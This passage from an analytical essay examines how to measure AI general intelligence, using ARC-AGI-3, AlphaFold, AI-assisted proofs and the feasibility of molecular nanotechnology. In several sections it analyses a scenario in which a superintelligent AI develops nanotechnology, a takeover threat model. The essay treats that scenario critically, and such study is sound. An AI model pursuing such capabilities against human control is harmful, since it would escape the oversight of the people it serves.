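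For practical purposes, it may be enough to test how long the note-taking workaround keeps working. If a system can still find and use its notes after six months, it is hard to say what it lacks, but a system that runs out of room after a day has a memory problem.

### Human abilities as the standard for a machine

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for visual reasoning, which includes recognising a shape after it has been rotated. Some items also fit machines badly. For example, drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds is worth 1% of the total, half as much as all of calculus.

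Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties will probably prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will probably have others that people lack, so they offer their list as a starting point.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives a more principled defence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest point. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and thinks researchers should first choose a range of problems. In his view, the only range they can meaningfully assess is the problems that matter to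 humans.

This is a good argument for using human tasks but a weaker one for using human faculties, because a machine might handle every problem people care about with abilities that divide up quite differently from human ones.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's deeper objection to any test of skill is that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. He describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and looks up the nearest match. With enough data, such a program could play almost any game well, but what it stored for one game would not help it play another.

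People take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using a general ability that would also have worked on other things. The same inference fails for a machine that engineers built to play chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has met before.

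Two people might learn a new card game to the same standard, one after five hands and the other after 500. They would then have equal skill, but the first would have shown more intelligence by this definition, provided that neither had played anything similar before. A tester can easily count the hands, but checking for earlier experience with similar games is much harder, especially for a model trained on most of the internet.

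*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That seems right, since someone who took twenty years to master a subject may now understand it better than anyone.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a set of 135 small games to measure this kind of learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

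The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring, which compares the number of actions the AI needs with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The formula limits the credit for beating people, so one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

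Only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking is not penalized, so a machine can ponder each move for an hour. Counting only actions follows from Chollet's interest in how much experience a learner needs, but it leaves out other kinds of efficiency.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished every level of each game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept only the games that met this standard. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't lower it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore far better than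 an ordinary player's.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet told Fast Company any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose very rapidly, to 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features.

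The two scores differ mostly because of memory. OpenAI had run into the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of moves with brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

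The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without any company's special features keeps comparisons fair. By the time it tested Astra, ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both the standard harness and the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapter also keeps Astra's reasoning.

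Memory made more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this result and warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol got its score in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

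The adapter doesn't necessarily inflate the 99.9%, because it lets a model remember its earlier thinking, as the people who set the human baseline could, without telling it anything about the games. A harness designed around the games is different. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the games, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. Much of the credit for the 97.1% therefore belongs to the researchers. The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, while the standard score measures how well Astra can decide what to write down.

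With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could win, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

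Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The ranking includes runs with either harness.

### After a perfect score

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed and predictable, and each level has a definite goal, even if the player must discover it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly regards the test as measuring fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

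Chollet's own objection to skill tests also applies here. The action count measures a model's experience within a game but not its earlier training. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them to raise its efficiency, just as others have used training to raise skill. The foundation suspects that models had already been trained heavily on puzzles from its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although it was not in the prompt.

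ARC-AGI-3 reduces the risk by keeping 110 of its games private and making them unlike the public ones. The recent scores are therefore good evidence of an ability to learn unfamiliar games, but outsiders still can't tell how much practice went into that ability.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises a different concern, that a machine may match human efficiency without forming the same abstractions or revising the same hypotheses as a person. This matters less if the aim is to find out what the machine can do. An alien that learned every game in half the usual number of moves would be a good learner, regardless of how it thought.

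The hardest question for all these tests is whether the abilities they measure carry over to long projects. The median human attempt at the games lasted about seven minutes, and a player knows at once when a level is over. Few jobs are that short or give such immediate feedback. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were among the models that failed to meet Epoch's employee standard on any task in November, despite the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

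Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they measure human-level cognition and never meant to predict automation. Morris and colleagues can't give quite the same reply, because one of their principles is that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. Burnell and colleagues argue that ability tests and trials on real work complement each other. A test of planning, for example, might explain why a system fails at long projects. They admit that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

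In Epoch's results, the models preferred their own output to better human work, which looks like poor metacognition. If scores on a metacognition test predicted which models make this mistake at work, employers would have a reason to care about the profile.

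## What solving one very hard problem shows about general intelligence

Tests of breadth use many tasks because a single good result may come from a machine that can do nothing else. The nanotechnology test instead relies on one enormous feat. Protein folding is a useful case for judging that approach because it was the AI's first big achievement in the 2008 scenario, and a special-purpose system has since solved much of the problem.

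### Is protein folding too hard to compute?

In 2013, readers of a paper by Yudkowsky argued online about whether protein folding was too hard for any computer. The worry came from a 1998 proof that the most widely studied mathematical model of folding is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for solving every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. If folding were that hard, even a superintelligence might never finish the first step of the scenario.

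One reply was that protein folding cannot be NP-hard, because proteins in cells fold all the time and no known physical process solves NP-hard problems. Others objected that NP-hardness describes a whole class of cases of unlimited size, so you can't infer from it how hard any particular case is. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard in general, but it is manageable for ten cities.

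The two sides were partly talking about different problems. The proof is about finding the lowest-energy arrangement of any chain. A real protein folds section by section as the ribosome releases it, and settles into a state that is stable enough but may not have the lowest energy. In prion diseases, proteins end up in another stable state that they normally can't reach. Similarly, a soap film stretched between a few pegs forms the shortest network connecting them, but with many pegs it often forms a longer one.

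Evolution has also filtered the proteins found in nature. A chain that took too long to fold would be useless to the organism that made it. And if changing one amino acid usually produced an unrelated shape, evolution could not have improved proteins by small steps.

An AI designing a protein for a new job might still run into chains whose folding is hard to predict, including kinds that evolution never kept. One commenter answered that it could choose chains that fold so strongly towards a single shape that even a crude simulation would predict it correctly. That seems right, since engineers in every field avoid designs they can't analyse.

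Worst-case hardness was therefore a poor reason to think that no machine could master folding, and the messiness of real cells was a better one. Another commenter's laboratory had rewritten a gene so that ribosomes read it much faster, without changing the protein's sequence. The protein misfolded because each section emerged before the previous one had finished folding.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

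CASP is a protein structure prediction contest held every two years. The organisers send teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The organisers then compare each team's predictions with the measurements. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts close to its true position. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 in the hardest category. Its median error in placing the backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's median error was nearly three times as large.

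The program works in four steps:

1. It takes the sequence and searches databases for evolutionary relatives, meaning similar chains from other organisms, then lines them up. It can also look up the measured shapes of similar proteins.
2. It looks for positions that change together. If position 95 tends to change whenever position 20 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other.
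3. A neural network combines these clues into an estimate of how every pair of positions relates, and places the atoms accordingly.
4. It feeds its result back in several times to refine it, and reports how confident it is in each part.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over half a century. Because the network learned from these experiments and from the results of evolution, it never had to simulate a protein folding, and the 2013 argument turned out to matter very little. Its accuracy dropped sharply when it could find fewer than about 30 relatives of the protein it was predicting.

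AlphaFold 2 left a lot unsolved. It predicted a protein chain's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It usually gave one shape, even for proteins that work by switching between several, and it could not give a meaningful one for proteins that have no settled shape. It was weaker on chains that hold their shape mainly through contacts with other chains, and it was unreliable about the effect of a single mutation. Later versions handle some of what it left unsolved, including proteins bound to DNA and to small molecules.

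AlphaFold 2 showed that people who had doubted any machine could predict protein folds this well were wrong. It achieved much of the scenario's first step but none of the rest. It could not have written to a laboratory, hired a technician or noticed that someone had mixed the wrong vials.

### Predicting a shape and designing one

Even the first step takes more than predicting protein shapes, because the AI in the scenario has to invent proteins that do particular jobs. Prediction lets a designer check a thousand proposed sequences and discard those that are predicted to fold wrongly. The designer still has to come up with the sequences and work out which shape would do the job. A protein with the right overall shape may still fail, since an enzyme can depend on atoms being in the right place to within a fraction of their own width.

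An invented protein has no evolutionary relatives either, so AlphaFold 2 lacks its best evidence. It still often predicts these proteins' shapes well, because designers favour regular, very stable ones, much as the commenter in 2013 expected.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized protein design and protein structure prediction as separate achievements. David Baker received half of the prize for design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for prediction. Neither achievement required artificial general intelligence. In 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's scenario, researchers used a special-purpose program called Rosetta to design enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme performs. Design programs have improved greatly since.

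### Chess and driverless cars

Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. As MIRI recounts, they added that there might be a trick that was to human chess playing what the wheel is to the leg. It would be supremely effective and perhaps very simple, but so unlike the human method that it would teach us little about thinking. They saw no sign of such a trick.

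Later writers were less cautious. In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it did not have general intelligence.

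Engineers found a narrower way to automate driving, as they had with chess, by using Google's detailed maps. Driving had seemed an even more reliable sign of general intelligence than chess, because it requires moving fast through a complicated and uncertain world with nobody to step in, and might occasionally involve a real moral dilemma.

These observers underestimated how many ways there are to do the tasks, though they were right about how hard the tasks are for people. A person who plays grandmaster chess or drives across a city uses abilities that also work on other tasks, and it was easy to assume that a machine would need the same abilities.

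### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and many resent it. A popular summary, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. If critics can withdraw any test after a machine passes it, no machine can ever count as intelligent.

Sometimes, though, new information justifies withdrawing a test. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough to win at chess, which people had not known in 1958. Learning this gave critics a good reason to give up the chess test, but those who gave it up only because a machine had passed were evading the result.

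One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the critic would have rejected the test if someone had described the method beforehand. In 1958, most people would surely have agreed that a machine that could only search 200 million chess positions a second would not be generally intelligent, even if it won. It also helps to ask the critic which feat would count now, because someone who can't name one is probably not arguing from evidence.

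A clear case of the AI effect occurred in 2026. After AI systems solved some of the simpler problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some observers concluded that all of his problems were trivial. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who works on these problems, replied with a list of ten important ones, several of which had led to decades of deep work. A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture on Bloom's list, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes.

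The conjecture was about how many pairs of points, among a given number on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry. Bloom thinks a person would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, want to carry the original construction into number theory, and know a rather specialised part of that field. He credits the AI with wide knowledge and "superhuman levels of patience".

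An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted played the result down somewhat, arguing that the model had cleverly combined existing ideas without pioneering any new technique. That is a fair comment about the proof, but a test of intelligence that required new techniques would also exclude most working mathematicians.

### How much one feat should count

Bayes' theorem shows why the discovery of a special-purpose route matters so much. Call the feat F. Let G mean that the machine is general and S that it is a special-purpose system. The theorem gives the probability of each, once the feat has happened:

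P(G | F) = P(F | G) × P(G) ÷ P(F)

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) ÷ P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F), which is hard to estimate:

P(G | F) ÷ P(S | F) = [P(F | G) ÷ P(F | S)] × [P(G) ÷ P(S)]

The coffee-test example uses this calculation, with the new odds on the left and the prior odds at the end. If P(F | G), the chance that a general system would succeed, stays the same, halving the chance that a special-purpose system would succeed doubles the odds of generality. A feat is therefore stronger evidence of generality when a special-purpose system was less likely to achieve it.

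An observer might think there is a 10% chance that a machine is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine would solve a very hard problem half the time. What the observer should conclude if the machine solves it then depends on how likely a special-purpose system would be to solve the same problem.

| Chance that a special-purpose system succeeds | Belief in generality after the feat |
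|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The table reflects the feat's difficulty only through this comparison. If both kinds of machine had a one-in-a-million chance, a success would be astonishing but would leave the odds unchanged.

The history of chess suggests that people should not trust their low estimates very far. Suppose the observer puts a special-purpose system's chance of success at 1%, but allows a 20% chance that there is a special-purpose route nobody has thought of, which would work half the time. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%. After the feat, the observer's belief that the system is general rises to only 34%, instead of 85%. However spectacular the feat, it can't multiply the odds of generality by more than five unless the observer first rules out the unknown route.

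Looking inside a machine can show whether it is generally intelligent. Anyone who knows that AlphaFold 2 takes in amino acid sequences and returns protein shapes can tell, without any calculation, that it is a special-purpose system. The formula is for cases where the observer doesn't know how the machine works or what else it can do.

### A problem named in advance

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence"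 in it the next day.

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Programs had already checked more than ten trillion of these zeros, but there are infinitely many, so the simplest special-purpose approach, checking them one by one, could not have proved the hypothesis.

The choice of problem also matters. A program with an independent 1% chance of solving each of 300 famous problems would have a 95% chance of solving at least one. Solving *some* famous problem is therefore weak evidence that a machine is good at hard problems generally, because it may have found the few that suited it. Yudkowsky points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes his remark,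 along with the argument that this success can't be put down to the AI choosing an easy target.

Naming a test early also gives engineers time to build a machine specifically for it, which was the problem with the coffee test. That risk seems smaller here, because nobody knew what sort of machine to build. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested it might take until 2050.

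Some of the credit belongs to Alpöge. By his account, he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then supplied a long series of steps that amazed him. He says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that Claude can carry out an approach, but somewhat weaker evidence that it can choose one.

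### Hundreds of other problems

A single proof could be a fluke, so the wider record is important. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows more of what the model did alone. The company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It describes 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. The model mostly worked from a single prompt (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), and each result took about three hours' worth of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI has not published the list of failures (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing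 maths problems*, 2026). Researchers would learn a good deal about the model's weaknesses from that list.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, and describe most of the results as general proofs. The release therefore does not support one possible special-purpose explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because a machine can search through many candidates and needs only one that works.

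The results cover algebra, geometry, probability and logic, so a separate trick for each problem is very unlikely, and together they are strong evidence of one broad mathematical ability. They are weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics, because a single system built for mathematics could have produced them all. Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze* describes one such system, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained by proving and disproving variations of problems in Lean and would have won a silver medal at the 2024 olympiad for school pupils, one point short of gold.

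It is not entirely clear which side of this line OpenAI's model falls on. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" and discusses evaluating such models on other sciences too. In September, the same model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, but TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* calls the model that did this a "specialized math model". Claude is easier to classify, since people already use its public versions for programming, business plans and much else, though Alpöge worked with internal ones.

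Testers can check the generality of models like these by giving them other work, so nobody has to infer it from a theorem. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it in 17 hours, according to the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Astra had also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games and attempted Epoch's office tasks. No chess computer could have done any two of these things. Astra's range is wide, even though its results on Epoch's tasks fell short of the standard for employees.

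Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the proof is evidence of general ability at tasks whose results can be definitively checked. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof works, then use the result to correct itself or to train on millions of attempts. No program can check whether a model has picked out the most important finding in a report, and this was one of the things models did badly at Epoch in the same month as the Riemann proof. There may be other reasons they did badly, such as a shortage of good examples of office work to learn from. Molecular machines would be a demanding test of Yudkowsky's idea, since the only final check on a design is to build it.

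## How far thought can go without experiments and factories

An AI might fail to build molecular machines because it isn't intelligent enough to design them. It might instead have a promising design but no laboratory in which to find the faults, or too little time to correct them. A tester who sees only that no machine was built can't tell which of these caused the failure.

How often a lack of laboratories is to blame for a failure depends on how much of the work a mind can do by reasoning alone, and informed people disagree widely about that. Yudkowsky's 2008 story allows about a week for the whole route to nanotechnology. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who investigated the technology in 2023, guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the pace of research then, if it ever worked.

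### Drexler's path from proteins to manufacturing

Drexler published a route from proteins to molecular manufacturing in 1981, when nobody could yet design a protein. He argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery. This machinery would position reactive molecules precisely enough to make complicated devices with every atom in its intended place.

Drexler's later essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* explains how this would work. The machinery brings two reactive molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, so that they bond where the designer wants. Repeating this produces a component, and larger devices join components into products that could be metres across and weigh tonnes. Small machines also work quickly, because an arm a million times shorter than a factory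 robot's completes a million times as many strokes per second if its tip moves at the same speed.

In Drexler's account, ordinary chemistry already supplies molecules that react with each other, and the machinery only has to restrict their movement so that they meet in the right way. He stresses that it would not have to pick up atoms one at a time.

Protein design then proved so difficult that the path stayed blocked for about 40 years. Drexler thinks AlphaFold and the newer programs that generate proteins have unblocked it. He is more cautious about the rest of the route, and writes that the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of many proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at these stages too, and AI to determine how fast they progress.

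If he is right about the bottleneck, an AI's intelligence would largely determine how fast it got through the chain. But in the best-documented attempt to build with diamond, the researchers had plenty of designs and could not carry them out.

### Ten months with diamond

That attempt relied on mechanosynthesis, a way of building in which a tool carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place. Chemists normally mix ingredients in a liquid or gas and rely on random collisions to bring them together.

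The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, began work on diamond mechanosynthesis in the early 2000s. Its members planned to demonstrate a single placement, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

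In one design, a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool at this scale can't simply grip an object and let go, so it has to form a chemical bond with the carbon and later break it. The calculations showed that the carbon bonds easily to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy convenient for single chemical bonds). But withdrawing the tool without the carbon takes about 5 electronvolts, and pulling the carbon back off the surface takes less, so the tool tends to come away with the carbon still attached.

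In the team's simulated trials, the better version of this tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. An experiment was the obvious way to find out which result was right.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team, although he had publicly criticised the whole programme. The team abandoned diamond after ten months. Only one group anywhere had imaged the atoms of the diamond surface they were working on, and without an image the researchers couldn't tell whether a tool had left anything behind. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the collaboration ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

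This history is good evidence that theorists can miss the obstacle that matters most. The published calculations dealt with bond energies and tool shapes, but the project stopped because nobody could see the surface. The history is weaker evidence for a 60-year wait, because one team working on diamond for ten months, in a programme with much less money than its organisers wanted, shows little about how fast a large, well-funded effort would go. Researchers also moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003, so mechanical placement is possible in at least some materials.

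The route in Yudkowsky's story starts with proteins, so it doesn't have to begin with a microscope tip and a diamond. titotal doubts that this helps much, because two tools that stick together on contact will still stick if proteins hold them, and a soft, jiggling protein seems a worse handle than a computer-controlled instrument. Both points are fair, but proteins have a large advantage in numbers, since a flask of bacteria can make trillions of copies of a protein overnight, while a microscope has only one tip.

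### What an accurate simulation costs

A mind without a laboratory could try to calculate what experiments would show. Physicists know the equations of quantum mechanics that govern how atoms bond. But every electron affects every other, so nobody can solve these equations exactly except for very small systems, and chemists use approximations instead.

The approximations differ greatly in how much computation they need. Density functional theory, which titotal uses, needs computation that grows roughly as the cube of the system's size. For coupled cluster, one of the most trusted accurate methods, it grows as the seventh power, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 2^7, or 128. If both kinds of calculation took an hour for ten atoms, the times for larger systems would be as follows.

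| Atoms | Work grows as the third power | Work grows as the seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 40 | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 80 | 3 weeks | 239 years |

Because the computation required grows with the seventh power of the system's size, a computer a million times as powerful can handle a system only about seven times as large. Each of these calculations covers only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow the atoms as they move, a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a single millisecond takes about a trillion steps.

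The methods that need less computation finish in time, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine a reaction's outcome. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company, who joined the online debate about titotal's findings, reported great difficulty getting laboratory results to match simulations that had run for days or weeks. The founder expects developing the technology to take years of laboratory work, whether people or machines do it.

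The founder also objected that faster computers would not make up for missing measurements, just as a team of geniuses could think for a billion years and still not know how many fingers someone was holding up behind their back. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of measured protein shapes, but no such collection exists for tools that place carbon on diamond. A machine could invent many quick approximations that fit all the known measurements but predict different results for a new reaction.

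The comparison goes too far, because no law of physics determines the number of fingers from anything the geniuses already know, whereas the known equations do determine how a given set of atoms will react. Others in the debate replied that a problem isn't necessarily hard just because a poor method takes a long time to solve it. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without simulating folding, and chemistry may allow a similar shortcut. Atoms far apart usually affect each other only weakly, so a program can often treat a large structure as many small, overlapping pieces. It can calculate some of those pieces accurately and use the results to train a fast neural network. Researchers already build such networks, and the founder described one that was trained on crystals and then did well on liquids and gases.

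But an experiment depends on facts that no equation contains. A sample may be dirty, a supplier may have sent the wrong grade of a chemical, or a surface the designer assumed was flat may have a step in it. titotal's example is a careless colleague who keeps contaminating the samples. A brilliant mind might guess that something had gone wrong, but it would need to look at the laboratory to find out what.

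### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing designs they know how to analyse, as protein designers do. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods. He did not think rods were the best way to compute, but in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronics of the same size, as *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains. He and Merkle later analysed a less conservative design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation.

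A designer can also allow a large margin for error. Freitas calculated that the pressure vessel in his artificial blood cell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but planned to fill it to only 1,000, so it would hold even if his estimate of its strength were fifty times too high.

With this policy, thought can go a long way towards showing that a finished machine would run, but it has more trouble showing how to build the first one. Drexler writes that existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind, and the sceptical founder largely agrees about the moving parts. If the parts are stiff, fairly large and slow enough that no bonds form or break, a program can treat atoms roughly as balls joined by springs, which takes little computation. But construction consists of forming bonds, and such simple methods fail there.

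A cautious designer could extend the same policy to chemistry by using only reactions that favour the wanted result by a wide margin. The diamond tool did not meet this condition, because the unwanted result took less energy. The AI could also start from reactions that enzymes already perform, which chemists have measured in great detail. Either choice reduces surprises but excludes many materials and routes. Nobody knows whether any complete route to molecular manufacturing avoids every step that is hard to predict.

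Some errors also come from assumptions that nobody thinks to question. Freitas calculated how fast tiny machines could multiply in the open air and treated the answer as an upper limit. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains that he relied on a false assumption from *Nanosystems*, so he thought most of each machine's mass would be radiation shielding. This made the machines look slower than they might be. An overly optimistic assumption could ruin a design even if it had a hundredfold margin everywhere else.

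### How much waiting intelligence can remove

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would need to run some experiments, but they think the delay would hardly hinder a superintelligence. They describe the engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect the testing to take very long. They are more cautious about the first AIs to surpass human intelligence, because those AIs may be unable to develop a technology even if physics allows it.

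One historical example is a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman worked out how far machines and records could shrink. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit, he calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust a two-hundredth of an inch wide. He was confident because DNA stores information even more densely. Computing later moved a long way in the direction he described.

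The example shows that a careful thinker can work out what is possible long before anyone can build it. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures, a modern two-terabyte memory card still holds only a fifty-seventh of what Feynman calculated would fit into his speck, and takes up more room. The industry needed more than sixty years and a series of increasingly expensive factories to get that far. Much of the delay was human thinking time, which an AI would cut, but nobody has measured how much.

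The benefit of faster thinking depends on what share of a project is thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. Suppose a project takes a human team 20 years, 15 thinking and five waiting for experiments. The superintelligence finishes the thinking in about 13 hours, but if it runs the same experiments it still waits five years, so the project goes only four times as fast.

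To do much better, the AI has to reduce the waiting, which a clever experimenter can do. Suppose exactly one of a million recipes works, and a test shows whether a batch contains it. Testing half of the remaining recipes each time takes about 20 rounds. An experimenter who can run 1,000 tests at once needs only two rounds, the first to find which of 1,000 batches contains the right recipe and the second to test each recipe in that batch. If each round takes a week, the search takes two weeks instead of about 20.

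Running tests side by side doesn't help when each step needs the product of the one before. In Yudkowsky's route, the first crude machine has to work before it can build the second. If there are four generations of machines and each takes ten week-long rounds to debug, the route takes 40 weeks, however fast the AI thinks between rounds.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two extremes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project achieves when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. This is close to the production function that Hanson had recommended to Yudkowsky. Amodei named five things that can limit the returns:

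- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- a shortage of data, as in particle physics, where theorists wait for results from accelerators;
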